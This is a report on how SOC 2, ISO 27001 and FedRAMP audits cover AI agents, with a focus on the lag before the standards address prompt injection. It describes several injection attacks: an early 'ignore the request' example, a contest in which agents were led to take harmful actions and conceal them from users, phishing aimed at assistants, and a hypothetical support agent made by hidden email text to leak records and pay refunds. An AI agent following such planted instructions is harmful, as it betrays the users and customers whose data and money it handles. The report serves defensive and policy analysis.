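# How slow-moving security standards set the bar for AI agent controls: SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP

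## How security certificates work and why AI agents strain them

SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP are widely used systems for outside assessors to judge the security of companies that handle other people's data. A hospital that rents payroll software cannot inspect the supplier's access logs itself, so it relies on an assessor's report or certificate. Most of the rules behind these documents suit accounts used by employees or by programs that do the same thing every time. An AI agent fits neither description because it is software, built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions through tools without a person approving each one. Companies now connect agents to customer records, payments and email.

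### Three kinds of assurance

SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). An independent accounting firm examines a supplier's controls, the measures that reduce security risks, such as a quarterly review of who has access to what. The firm judges those controls against criteria for security and, if the supplier wishes, for availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. The most demanding version, a Type 2 report, covers a period rather than a single day. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) lists its three parts as management's description of the system, its written assertion that the controls were well designed and worked throughout the period, and the accountant's opinion, with a list of the tests and their results.

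Management writes the description, so it has a large say over which systems, services and period the audit covers. If the supplier relies on another company, management may also carve that company's controls out of the examination. A firm whose agent runs on a rented language model could leave the model's maker outside the audit. The accountant gives reasonable assurance that the supplier met its own service commitments under the criteria, so a supplier that has promised nothing about its agent's behaviour gives the accountant fewer promises to test. The assurance also depends on the accountant having done the work. The AICPA says on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about the business practices of a vendor in this trade.

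ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and its committees revise it about once a decade. Under ISO 27001, a certification body audits the company and issues a certificate, whereas SOC 2 produces an examination report and no certificate, according to arc42's *SOC 2* entry. An accreditation body vouches for the ISO 27001 certification body. The ISO 27001 audit covers the company's process for finding risks, choosing controls and correcting mistakes. A buyer who sees only the certificate learns that the process passed and what it covered, but little about individual tests.

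FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, covers cloud services that US government agencies use. The White House budget office set it up by memorandum in December 2011 so that agencies could reuse one another's security reviews (Young, 2024, *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)*). It is based on a catalogue of controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). FedRAMP now calls its approval of a service a certification, while the statute and older documents call it a FedRAMP authorization. Each agency must still issue a separate Authorization to Operate before it uses the service. FedRAMP describes the older of its two certification types, Rev5, as a point-in-time assessment "based primarily on a review of filed paperwork". The newer type, 20x, requires suppliers to keep validating their security as it changes.

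Evidence gathered for one regime can also count toward another. Since August 2026, a supplier has been able to use a SOC 2 Type 2 report to apply for Class A, FedRAMP's entry-level certification (FedRAMP, 2026). An AI agent that the accountant did not properly examine could therefore reach government agencies on the basis of the same report, though agencies are not supposed to use a Class A service for more than twelve months unless its supplier is seeking a higher class.

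### How a certificate becomes the definition of adequate

Private buyers can ask a supplier anything, but many ask for the report. Pierce (2026) writes in *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* that SOC 2 is the standard most online software companies, data centres and managed service providers hear about during a sale, and that security questionnaires often end with a request for the report. Pierce's firm sells these audits, so "most" deserves some caution. Still, a supplier without a report may lose the contract this quarter, while one with a report probably won't, even if its agent is badly designed. Some US states add to the incentive by making following a recognised framework a legal defence after a breach.

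For federal agencies the point is a matter of law. Under the U.S. Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies*, the security assessment in a FedRAMP package "shall be presumed adequate" for an agency's own authorization. Agencies keep their general duty to protect information, and an agency head may add requirements on finding a "demonstrable need". The program's rules for agencies, which FedRAMP (2026) issued in June, turn the presumption into a prohibition: an agency must not require further information from a certified service unless its head or a delegate determines such a need and notifies FedRAMP. Clarifying questions remain free. So an official who wants test results showing how a certified service's agent handles hostile email, where FedRAMP's rules do not already require them, has to make a formal case first. Whatever the rules omit, the buyer can obtain only by exception. (The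 statute itself lapses in December 2027 unless Congress renews it.)

### What an agent adds to a service account

A nonhuman identity is an account or credential that only software uses. Such identities existed long before language models. Examples include the service account that a nightly backup runs under; an API key, which is a secret string that a program presents to another company's service; and an OAuth token, which lets one application act in another on behalf of a user or company, within stated permissions.

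These identities far outnumber people, but the exact ratio is uncertain. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) gives ratios of both more than 80 to 1 and as high as 144 to 1. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) traces the higher ratio to an analysis of 27 million enterprise identities. It also cites a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. If those figures are roughly right, many companies could not tell from their logs which of several programs took a given action.

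An ordinary service account is predictable. An engineer can read the backup script it runs and list everything it will do. An agent chooses its actions as it goes, and Otsuka and colleagues note that the same model can respond differently to the same input, so a credential proves an agent's identity but not how it will behave. Kurtz and Krawiecka add that somebody may have authorised each step an agent takes, while the whole sequence produces a result that nobody approved. For example, an agent may be allowed to look up customers and send emails, but emailing a customer's record to a stranger is a data breach.

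The agent also acts on delegated authority, and its access token may grant more permissions than the person making a request has. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program with legitimate permissions that is tricked into using them by someone who lacks them. Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack*, a month-long test of two workplace assistants in live use, found that they acted through over-privileged service accounts instead of using the requester's permissions.

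However, text can redirect an agent, unlike any earlier holder of a credential. A backup script, for example, does not change what it does because of something in the files it copies.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection occurs when someone places text in material an agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which the language model GPT-3 was told to translate a passage into French, but the passage contained an instruction to ignore that request and output a joke phrase, which GPT-3 did. The next day, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security hole and named it after SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them.

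Willison at first hoped for a fix like the one for SQL injection, which programmers prevent by passing commands and data to the database separately, so that it never runs the data as a command. By April 2023 he had added a note that an equivalent for language models looked extremely difficult, if not impossible. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explained why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from December 2025. A language model has no separate channel for instructions because it predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from everything before it. Filters and special training make an attack harder, but they don't separate instructions from data. David C calls the models "inherently confusable" deputies and thinks the flaw may never go away entirely. He recommends putting limits in ordinary code around the model and reducing its privileges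 to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 participants attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios. The attacker controlled one item that the agent would read, such as an email or a code file. To win, the attacker had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, conceal this from the user in its final reply. Participants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually lack these advantages, so the researchers treat the rates as an upper bound for one-shot attacks. The models also date from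 2025, and newer ones may resist better. Even a 0.5% success rate is a concern, though, because attackers can send more emails for free, and successes kept accumulating at a steady rate throughout the contest.

Outside the contests, the security company Barracuda found phishing messages written to manipulate both the recipient and their AI assistant, according to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026).

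### A support agent and five questions

A company that sells software subscriptions might use an AI agent to answer customer email. The agent would read every incoming message, hold an OAuth token to the customer database and could issue refunds, with no employee approving individual replies or payments. This is an ordinary design. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes customer-service agents that retrieve order histories and process refunds. It is also vulnerable to attack. In 2025, researchers got complete records out of a test agent connected to a Salesforce customer database, according to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*.

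Now someone sends a complaint with hidden white-on-white text telling the agent to look up another customer, include that customer's details in the reply and refund the last three invoices. If the agent complies, the access log looks normal, because the token is valid, the database query is within the agent's permissions and refunds are part of its job. Controls against stolen passwords don't help, because no password was stolen. Under David C's advice, either the agent should never have had these powers while reading strangers' mail, or ordinary code should have limited it to the sender's own record and capped the refund.

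Five questions bring out how far a security regime reaches this agent.

1. **Must the company inventory the agent?** An auditor draws samples from lists. If the agent is on no list, nobody will examine it except by luck.
2. **Must it have its own identity?** If the agent shares a key with the billing system, investigators cannot separate its refunds from legitimate ones, and the company cannot shut it off without stopping billing.
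3. **How often does someone review its permissions?** A quarterly review can catch a token that still opens a database the agent no longer needs. It cannot catch misuse of a permission the agent does need.
4. **Would the audit test its behaviour under injected instructions?** Checking that a policy on AI exists is a different exercise from sending the agent hostile email.
5. **When would a new rule bind?** A requirement published today may not affect any audit for years.

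The fourth question is hard to answer with a small sample or a yearly audit. Suppose each hostile email succeeds with probability 0.5%, the best rate in the contest, and that attempts are independent. An auditor who sends 25 emails has a chance of 0.995 to the power 25, about 88%, of seeing no failure at all. A 95% chance of seeing at least one takes roughly 600 emails. Skilled attackers adapt and succeed more often than this calculation suggests, but an auditor who used a sample as small as those drawn from access records would still pass most vulnerable agents. The results also go out of date quickly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the organisers ran the same contest six times between late 2025 and August 2026, with government institutes and model developers as partners, a period in which a yearly audit would have taken place once.

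### Standards lag

The fifth question needs a measure. Standards lag is the time from the public description of a risk to the first audits under a binding rule that addresses it. Write D for the date someone publicly describes the risk, P for publication of a rule, M for the date the rule becomes mandatory and A for the first completed audit under it. Then:

lag = (P − D) + (M − P) + (A − M)

The three intervals add up to A − D, but they have different causes. The first is the time taken by committees and consultations. The second is a grace period, which suppliers usually want. The third depends on the audit calendar. If a rule becomes mandatory on 1 January and a SOC 2 report covers the following twelve months, the accountant cannot sign the report until the next January.

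The lag for prompt injection is measured from 12 September 2022, so any regime without a binding rule by December 2026 has a lag of more than four years that is still growing. Poor timing can lengthen the first interval. Nannini and colleagues describe a draft European standard on AI cybersecurity whose drafting cycle ended before researchers had published the main classifications of attacks on agents, so the working documents did not reflect them. The second interval can be very short. FedRAMP launched its 2026 rules on 24 June, and those for agencies took full effect ten days later, on 4 July. But the agency rules mostly restate existing duties, so they are a poor guide to how fast a new technical requirement could bind suppliers. FedRAMP intends to update its rules every year, and its *Updating to 2026 Rules* warns that providers who fail to adjust will lose certification.

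### Missing, stale and unapplied rules

A long lag matters only if the existing rules fail to cover the risk, which can happen in different ways. A rule is missing if the standard does not address the risk. For example, if nothing in a standard calls for tests under injected instructions, the support agent can pass every audit without being tested that way. A rule is stale if it is still enforced after evidence has shown it to be useless or harmful. The usual candidate is the old requirement that staff change their passwords on a schedule. A rule is unapplied if it is broad enough to cover agents, but organisations or auditors apply it only to people. For instance, a standard may require regular review of all access, and the company may meet it by exporting a list of employees that omits the agent's token.

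Kurtz and Krawiecka make a similar complaint about AI regulation, which they find over-specified where technology has moved on and under-specified on matters such as which tools an agent may use. Their complaint covers stale and missing rules but not existing rules that go unapplied, which need a different remedy. Faster drafting helps only where a rule is missing, and a stale rule needs someone willing to repeal it. An auditor could start applying an existing rule immediately by asking for the full list of accounts.

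Researchers disagree about which failure is the main one for agents. Otsuka and colleagues argue that identity systems designed for humans can't be extended to agents, which would mean that most of the gaps are missing rules. Nannini and colleagues, writing about the EU's AI Act, argue that the existing framework already addresses the risks of agents in principle and that the hard part is working out how it applies. For security audits, the answer probably depends on the audit question. Auditors can extend an inventory or an access review to an agent fairly easily, but rules written for employees have no close equivalent to testing an agent with injected instructions.

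### What would show that rules divert effort

The more serious criticism of outdated rules is that they draw effort away from real agent risks. Showing this requires measuring where effort went and comparing it with what would have happened otherwise.

Suppose the subscription company's security team spends 600 hours a year on access reviews and evidence for auditors, and 20 on the support agent. This gap is weak evidence that the audit takes time away from the agent. Without the audit, management might have cut the 600 hours from the budget, or the team might have spent them on other work unrelated to agents. The audit may even be the reason the team has 20 hours for the agent, if the company hired its security staff to get certified.

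The comparison could be between companies the rule covers and similar ones it does not, or between the same companies before and after a rule changed. Comparing certified firms with uncertified ones gives weaker evidence, since firms that seek certificates may already care more about security or may hold data that attracts more attacks. A breach at a certified company is weaker evidence still, because it shows that a control failed or that the audit never covered the system, but not how staff would have spent their time under different rules.

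Hours are also an imperfect measure of what a rule displaces. Filtering may never fully stop prompt injection, so an afternoon spent capping refunds and limiting the agent to the sender's own record could be worth more than months of other work. A rule that takes only a few hours could therefore displace more important work than one that takes hundreds.

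## SOC 2: criteria from 2017 and the revision proposed in 2026

In a SOC 2 audit, the company's managers select the controls, so the company decides most of the work it will have to prove. An accountant judges the controls against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which describe what a well-run system should achieve but prescribe little of a security team's work on access reviews and audit evidence. The current criteria date from 2017. The AICPA revised the accompanying guidance in 2022 and proposed replacement criteria in October 2026.

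### How the examination works

According to an appendix from the Department of Labor (2022), the accountant judges management's description of the system against one set of criteria, and the design and operation of the controls against another, the Trust Services Criteria. A Type 1 report covers only the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also gives an opinion on their operation and lists the tests. Suppose the subscription company caps its support agent's refunds at $100. A Type 1 report could confirm that the cap was properly designed on 1 March, but only a Type 2 report could show whether it was working in June.

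An audit limited to security uses 33 criteria. Seventeen restate principles from COSO, a general framework for internal control, on matters such as board oversight and risk assessment. The other sixteen cover access, day-to-day operations, changes to systems, and risks from disruptions and vendors. In a label such as CC6.1, CC6 is the series and 1 is the criterion's number within it.

Many of the criteria contain the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives", so what they require of a supplier depends partly on its objectives. According to the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), a supplier's objectives in a SOC 2 audit are its commitments to customers and the system requirements that follow from them. Commitments appear in contracts, service agreements and public statements such as privacy notices. If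 the subscription company promised all its customers that the support agent would show a record only to the person it belongs to, the accountant would have to consider whether the controls achieve that.

### Why the criteria are not a checklist

The text of SOC 2 is closer to a list of aims, despite its reputation as a box-ticking exercise. Colby (2023) points out in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* that the criteria do not define the controls. For example, CC6.1 calls for logical access security over protected information but prescribes no password length or schedule for changing passwords.

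The AICPA lists points of focus under each criterion as guidance on what meeting it may involve. Managers may adapt or replace a point, and the accountant need not assess whether the company has addressed each one. According to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, the test is whether the company's controls materially meet the criteria.

Wasted effort on outdated rules under SOC 2 is more likely to come from a company's own list of controls, or from a template it bought, than from the AICPA's wording. For example, a company that tells its auditor it forces a password change every ninety days must produce evidence that it did so, although CC6.1 contains no such rule. If the control is useless, the company can replace it before the next audit, as long as it has not promised the practice to a customer and its auditor accepts the replacement. This freedom to choose controls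 also lets a company adopt strong controls for an AI agent, or very few.

### The agent's access: CC6.1 to CC6.3

The wording of the criteria has stayed the same since 2017, but some of the points of focus in the March 2020 edition changed in 2022.

CC6.1 covers software as well as people. One of its points of focus in the 2020 edition reads "Persons, infrastructure, and software are identified and authenticated", and another describes registering and authorising new software before it receives credentials, then removing those credentials when it no longer needs access. An auditor could use these to ask for the support agent's registration record and the name of whoever approved its OAuth token. The auditor could also export the list of active tokens directly from the customer database and compare it with the company's inventory. The text does not specify whether an agent that shares an API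 key with the billing system counts as identified. A strict auditor would say no, because the key does not distinguish the agent from the billing system.

CC6.2 is harder to apply to agents. It requires a company to register and authorise new "users" before giving them credentials, and to remove the credentials when their authorisation ends, but it does not specify whether a user can be software. In the 2020 edition, its points of focus refer mainly to people and include a periodic review for "unnecessary and inappropriate individuals with credentials". A company could carry out that review using a list of employees. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, reports that agents built inside customer databases and project trackers often run on employees' credentials. The list would show only the employee whose credentials the agent uses.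 A manager reviewing it would see, for example, a support supervisor with reasonable access and approve the access.

Even with a complete list, an auditor may miss the support agent. A company with 40 employees and 80 nonhuman identities per employee, the lower of the ratios that Kurtz and Krawiecka give, would have 3,240 entries on its list. An auditor who draws 25 at random has less than a 1% chance of picking the agent. To be sure of examining it, the auditor has to choose it deliberately because it is risky, which takes professional judgment.

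CC6.3 comes closest to addressing the agent's real weakness. The company must grant, change and remove access to data, software and functions according to roles, responsibilities or the design of the system, "giving consideration to the concepts of least privilege and segregation of duties". Least privilege means giving an account only the access its job needs. Segregation of duties means splitting a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. The support agent does badly on both, since it can open any customer's record and can both decide on a refund and pay it. An auditor could ask why the token covers the whole database and why no employee approves large refunds. However, the company can consider both concepts and then decide not to apply them. A memo explaining that the agent must be able to answer any customer might satisfy one auditor and not another.

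### Monitoring and change: CC7.2 and CC8.1

CC7.2 requires a company to monitor its systems for anomalies that indicate malicious acts, natural disasters or errors, and to analyse whether they are security events. The hidden instruction in the complaint email is a malicious act, so the criterion covers the attack. But its 2020 points of focus list the kinds of event that detection should catch, including stolen credentials, access from outside, unauthorised software and "unauthorized actions of authorized personnel". An agent obeying a stranger fits none of the listed kinds well. The last of these examples is the closest, if an agent can count as personnel.

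Whether the company would notice the attack depends on what it treats as an anomaly. The attack would not trigger alerts on failed logins. An alert that compares each email's sender with the customer whose record the agent opened would probably catch it. An auditor could ask for either kind of alert, then check that someone investigated a sample of the alerts.

CC8.1 requires the company to authorise, document, test and approve changes to infrastructure, data, software and procedures. For ordinary software, the auditor samples the release log and checks for a test result and a signature. An agent can change without an entry in that log. A support manager might rewrite its standing instructions in a text box, or the language model's maker might replace the model behind it. An auditor could reasonably insist that the company treat an edit to the instructions as a software change. A change by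 the model's maker is harder to handle under CC8.1, because the company did not make it and may hear of it late. It may fit better under CC9.2, which covers vendor risk.

Of these five criteria, CC8.1 comes closest to requiring a company to send the agent hostile email, because it includes the word "tests", but it does not specify what the tests should look for. A company could ask the new version ten routine customer questions, confirm that the answers are polite and correct, and have a real test to show the auditor.

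### Two clean reports

Two suppliers with the same kind of support agent could therefore meet the same criteria with very different evidence. The companies in this table are invented.

| Criterion | Company A and its auditor | Company B and its auditor |
|---|---|---|
| CC6.2 | Managers review a list of employees each quarter. The auditor checks 25 names. | Managers review employees, keys and tokens. The auditor picks out the agent's token and traces its approval. |
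| CC6.3 | A memo explains why the agent needs the whole database. The auditor reads it. | Ordinary code limits each lookup to the sender's own record. The auditor tries to open someone else's. |
| CC7.2 | The system raises an alert on repeated failed logins. The auditor checks that staff followed up. | The system also raises an alert when sender and record do not match. The auditor triggers one. |
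| CC8.1 | Staff try ten routine questions before each release. The auditor looks for a signature. | Staff also send several hundred hostile emails. The auditor examines the results. |

Both accountants could give a clean opinion. A stricter one might reject Company A's memo, but the wording of CC6.3 doesn't require that. A buyer can still tell the two companies apart by reading the tests included in a Type 2 report. A buyer who read only the opinion, or only asked whether the supplier had a SOC 2 report, would miss the difference.

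### What the AICPA changed in 2022

The AICPA last updated its guidance on the Trust Services Criteria in autumn 2022. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) explains that the criteria stayed the same while the points of focus changed. The revised points on access encourage companies to consider all relevant types of access, and EY's list of types includes "system and service accounts", which suggests that SOC 2 does cover nonhuman identities. The revision also split risk assessment into smaller steps. A company identifies threats and vulnerabilities, then estimates how likely they are to combine and how serious the result would be.

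Willison had described prompt injection only that September, and the revision came out within about two months of his post, so it could hardly have dealt with the problem.

### The draft of October 2026

In late October 2026 the AICPA opened a public consultation on new SOC 2 criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes a restructuring that would combine overlapping concepts, remove criteria that are no longer necessary, add requirements in areas that need more attention, and reword the rest to a consistent standard. Comments are due by 15 January 2027 (Umesh, 2026; O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). If the AICPA approves the new criteria, they will apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, and companies may adopt them earlier. Varner (2026), writing for the audit firm Schellman, expects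 a release in 2027 and warns that the text may change before then. Commentary from before October 2026 saying that the AICPA has no such draft is out of date.

The draft's new points of focus cover seven AI topics:

- AI governance
- model monitoring
- prompt manipulation
- data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from
- disclosure of AI-generated outputs
- management of training data
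- risks from automated decisions

Prompt manipulation is the most relevant point for the support agent, because an auditor can cite it when asking how the company handles hostile email. The point on automated decisions could cover refunds. Data poisoning and training data matter less to a company that rents its model and does no training.

Umesh's list has no item on giving each agent its own identity or limiting what an agent may do. The draft may still cover these controls, because it also rewords existing material and the 2022 points on access already mention service accounts. But David C advised restricting the agent's privileges. If the final criteria mention manipulated prompts under AI and leave permissions to a general passage on access, a company could address the AI point by filtering incoming email and leave the agent's token as broad as before. Respondents to the consultation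 have until mid-January to ask for the AI point to be linked to the passage on access.

A separate proposal followed in November. O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, reports that the AICPA wants comments on new criteria for how a company describes its system. Buyers would rely on this description to learn whether the system uses an agent, but management might write only that "the support platform processes customer inquiries", which is true whether people or software send the replies. If the final version required suppliers to disclose which functions an agent performs and which systems it can reach, buyers would know what to ask about, and an auditor would find it harder to leave the agent out of the tests.

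### The lag for prompt injection

These dates make it possible to estimate SOC 2's standards lag for prompt injection, counted from 12 September 2022.

| Event | Date | Time since start |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation opens | Late October 2026 | 4 years 1 month |
| Comments close | 15 January 2027 | 4 years 4 months |
| New criteria apply | 31 December 2027 | 5 years 3 months |
| First twelve-month period ends | 30 December 2028 | 6 years 3 months |

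An accountant could sign the first twelve-month Type 2 report under the new criteria on 31 December 2028 at the earliest, which makes the lag from Willison's post at least 6 years and 3 months. In practice, the final tests and the writing would push the report into 2029. For a company whose audit year begins on 1 December, the first full year under the new criteria would end on 30 November 2029, more than seven years after the post.

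This timeline assumes that an engagement starts when the period under audit starts. If the AICPA means the day the accountant begins work, a report on calendar year 2027 could fall under the new criteria and appear early in 2028, about a year sooner. A company could also choose a six-month period and have its report in July 2028. Companies that adopt the criteria early might report sooner still, but nothing would require them to do so.

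Most of the delay comes before publication. Even if the AICPA had issued the final text the day after comments closed, more than four of the six years would already have passed. The proposed timetable allows about 26 months from the draft to the first compulsory twelve-month report, close to the roughly 27 months the previous revision took. The AICPA issued that earlier draft on 19 September 2016, according to IAS Plus' *AICPA Proposed Revision of Trust Services Criteria* (2017), and the final criteria in April 2017, according to its own *Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, and Confidentiality*. The criteria became compulsory for reports on periods ending on or after 15 December 2018, according to CLA's *New SOC 2 Report Framework Addresses Emerging Risks* (2019).

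The AICPA is moving at nearly the same pace as last time, which is defensible for a process that includes public comment and ends with a year-long audit. The larger problem is the four years before the draft. The AICPA could shorten the total time most by issuing short amendments on single risks between its large revisions, as it did with points of focus in 2022.

### Do the old criteria already cover agents?

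A defender of SOC 2 could argue, with good reason, that this calculation measures the wrong thing because auditors never needed new wording. The introduction to the criteria lists new technologies among the sources of risk that a company must address. CC7.1, which is a criterion rather than a point of focus, requires procedures to identify "susceptibilities to newly discovered vulnerabilities". Prompt injection was a newly discovered vulnerability in late 2022, so an auditor could have raised it in the next examination, after a lag of about a year.

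The reply is largely right about identity and permissions. CC6.1 and CC6.3 already cover software that holds credentials, so an auditor can examine the agent's access today. If nobody reviews the agent's token, an existing rule is not being applied.

The reply is weaker on testing the agent's behaviour. A company can meet CC7.1 with the methods in the criterion's points of focus, which are configuration standards, monitoring for changed files and periodic vulnerability scans. A conventional scan might find an outdated software library on the agent's server, but it would not reveal that the agent follows instructions written in white text in a complaint. An auditor could demand more, but would have to justify it with a broad phrase to a client that had followed the published guidance.

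The proposed revision is also weaker because points of focus are optional. Companies need not address each one today, and if the AICPA keeps that principle, they will not have to address the one on prompt manipulation in 2028 either. In that case, on a strict reading of "binding rule", the lag has no end date. The end of 2028 is the earliest that a twelve-month report could follow compulsory criteria whose guidance mentions the attack, but that guidance would not make a test for it compulsory.

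Optional guidance can still change behaviour. In 2022 EY told companies to consider whether and how their controls addressed the new points, and if an auditor asks about each one, the client has to explain any omission. The mention of service accounts is a rough test of this effect. Four years later, Markovic still describes agents bypassing identity controls, and Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only about a fifth of organisations treat agents as separate identities. Neither source distinguishes companies with SOC 2 reports from the rest, so the guidance may have helped somewhat, but it clearly did not make the practice universal.

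The AICPA has meanwhile teamed up with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company on a separate certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). This suggests that the AICPA doesn't think SOC 2 tells buyers everything they need to know about agents.

### Weak audits

All of this assumes that the accountant exercises judgment, but in 2026 the AICPA acknowledged that some do not. Carl Mayes, the institute's vice president for ethics and firm quality, said in the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* that some firms rely too heavily on outside SOC platforms, which are software services that help a company collect evidence and prepare for its audit. According to a Journal of Accountancy podcast, promises of "fast and easy" reports have also raised concerns about credibility.

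If an accounting firm's reports for different clients contain identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, the firm probably did not design its audits around each client's risks. The AICPA treats such work as "nonconforming", meaning that it falls materially short of professional standards.

The AICPA's main remedy is peer review, in which outside accountants inspect a firm's completed work. A May 2026 alert told reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. They should also find out which platforms the firm uses, whether its timelines are plausible and whether it tailors its work. If the risk looks high, they may select several engagements, often about five, from different partners and compare them with one another and with the previous year's reports. A firm that fails may have to revise its quality system or submit completed audits to an outside check. AICPA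 staff also planned to start contacting the leaders of upcoming reviews directly in June.

Comparing files is a sensible way to catch copying, which a reviewer with only one file could not see. But peer review happens after buyers have relied on the reports, and the article gives no count of nonconforming audits, so the size of the problem remains unknown.

Copied audits are especially bad at finding agent risks. The broad wording of CC6.3 or CC7.1 applies to the support agent only if someone asks what is unusual about this company, and a standard template skips that step. But if a large platform added a hostile-email test to its standard template, many suppliers might run one long before 2028. The accountant would still have to check that the test suited each client's agent.

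The allegations against Delve, a compliance firm, are relevant to this debate, but the AICPA's public statements establish little about them. The AICPA does not name a vendor in its published account of the peer-review instructions, and its inquiry into anonymous allegations does not show that they are true. Even proof that a platform committed misconduct would not show whether the accountants who signed the reports had done their own testing. Mayes says they must do that testing whatever tools they use.

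## ISO 27001: a management standard revised about once a decade

Like SOC 2, ISO 27001 lets the company choose its controls, but it specifies how the company must make that choice. The company must identify its risks, decide what to do about each one, and check the result against a reference list of 93 controls. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the standard. Its three editions appeared in 2005, October 2013 and October 2022.

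### What the certificate covers

An ISO 27001 certificate covers an information security management system, meaning the policies, duties and routines a company uses to handle risks to its information. Clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022) set out the requirements, which are the same for every type of company. A company that claims to conform must meet all of them. The company sets the scope of the system itself, after considering how its work depends on other firms.

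Clause 6 contains the central procedure. The subscription company from the earlier sections would apply it to its support agent roughly like this:

1. The company sets criteria for the risks it is willing to accept.
2. It identifies a risk, such as the agent emailing one customer's record to another, and names a risk owner, perhaps the head of support.
3. It estimates the consequences and the realistic likelihood, and compares the result with its criteria.
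4. If the risk is too high, it chooses controls, such as limiting each lookup to the sender's own record.
5. It compares those controls with the reference list, Annex A, to check that it has not overlooked a necessary one.
6. It writes a statement of applicability and a treatment plan. The risk owner approves the plan and accepts whatever risk remains.

The company must repeat the assessment at planned intervals and whenever "significant changes are proposed or occur". Giving a language model the power to pay refunds ought to count as significant, but the company decides whether it does, and the auditor sees that decision only later.

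The company sets its own criteria for accepting risk, so it can be certified even if its agent is badly restricted. The head of support could decide that an occasional leaked record is tolerable and sign off on the risk. An auditor could object that the likelihood estimate ignores public evidence, such as the contest that Dziemian and colleagues reported, but would find it harder to object to the amount of risk the company is willing to accept.

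### The statement of applicability

The statement of applicability lists the controls the company considers necessary, why it included them, and whether it has implemented them. It also gives the reason for excluding any Annex A control. A few rows from the subscription company's statement might look like this (the entries are invented).

| Control | Source | Included? | Reason | Implemented? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
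| Identity management | Annex A, 5.16 | Yes | Staff and software hold credentials to customer data | Yes |
| Outsourced development | Annex A, 8.30 | No | The company writes all its own software | – |
| Agent lookups limited to the sender's record | Company's own | Yes | Hidden instructions in email could make the agent leak data | Yes |
| Refund cap of $100 for the agent | Company's own | Yes | Limits the loss from one successful attack | Planned for March |

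The last two rows do not depend on a revision of the standard. Notes to clause 6.1.3 allow a company to design its own controls or take them from any source. They also describe the list in Annex A as "not exhaustive". The company could have added a row on prompt injection the day after Willison named the attack in September 2022, and an auditor could then have checked whether the control worked.

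### The support agent under the 2022 controls

Annex A states each control in a sentence or two. The full text of the identity management control is "The full life cycle of identities shall be managed." A companion standard, ISO 27002, adds guidance on each control and uses "should" where Annex A uses "shall". The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the 2022 edition of ISO 27002 unchanged as *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022).

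The guidance on identity management covers software directly. Identities assigned to nonhuman entities should have "appropriately segregated approval and independent ongoing oversight". In practice, the engineer who wants a token for the support agent should not also be the person who approves it, and somebody other than the agent's operator should keep watching it. This was new in 2022. The corresponding 2013 control had no guidance on nonhuman identities and dealt only with user IDs, according to ISMS.online's *What Is the Purpose of Control 5.16?*

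The guidance doesn't define "oversight", and how well it fits an agent depends on what the word covers. The more natural reading covers only the credential, because the surrounding items concern issuing, sharing, disabling and recording identities. Under that reading, an organization checks that the account still has a purpose and an owner, and that nobody has leaked the key. Those checks are nearly enough for a backup script but not for an agent. A strict auditor might read "ongoing oversight" as covering the agent's actions too.

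It also leaves some room for shared keys. The guidance restricts identities shared by several people but has no matching item for identities shared by several programs. A company that runs its agent and its billing system on one API key could cite that omission. The argument is weak, though, because the control's stated purpose is to uniquely identify "individuals and systems".

Control 5.18 requires the company to review access rights. The guidance ties these reviews to events such as a promotion, a change of job or a departure, and adds a check on privileged access. For an agent, the comparable events are new instructions, a connection to another tool or a different underlying model, but the company has to work this out for itself. If it doesn't, the agent's token may go unreviewed for years, even though the rule plainly covers access by software.

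The control on privileged access, 8.2, is the most useful of the four. Its purpose mentions "software components and services" as well as users, and it defines privileged rights as those that let an identity do what typical users or processes cannot. Opening any customer's record and paying refunds arguably qualifies. The guidance advises against using a privileged identity for everyday tasks such as checking email, which is the support agent's entire job. Although written with human administrators in mind, it therefore advises against much the same design that David C warned against. The company can avoid this conclusion by classifying the token as ordinary access, and an auditor would then have to argue that the access is privileged.

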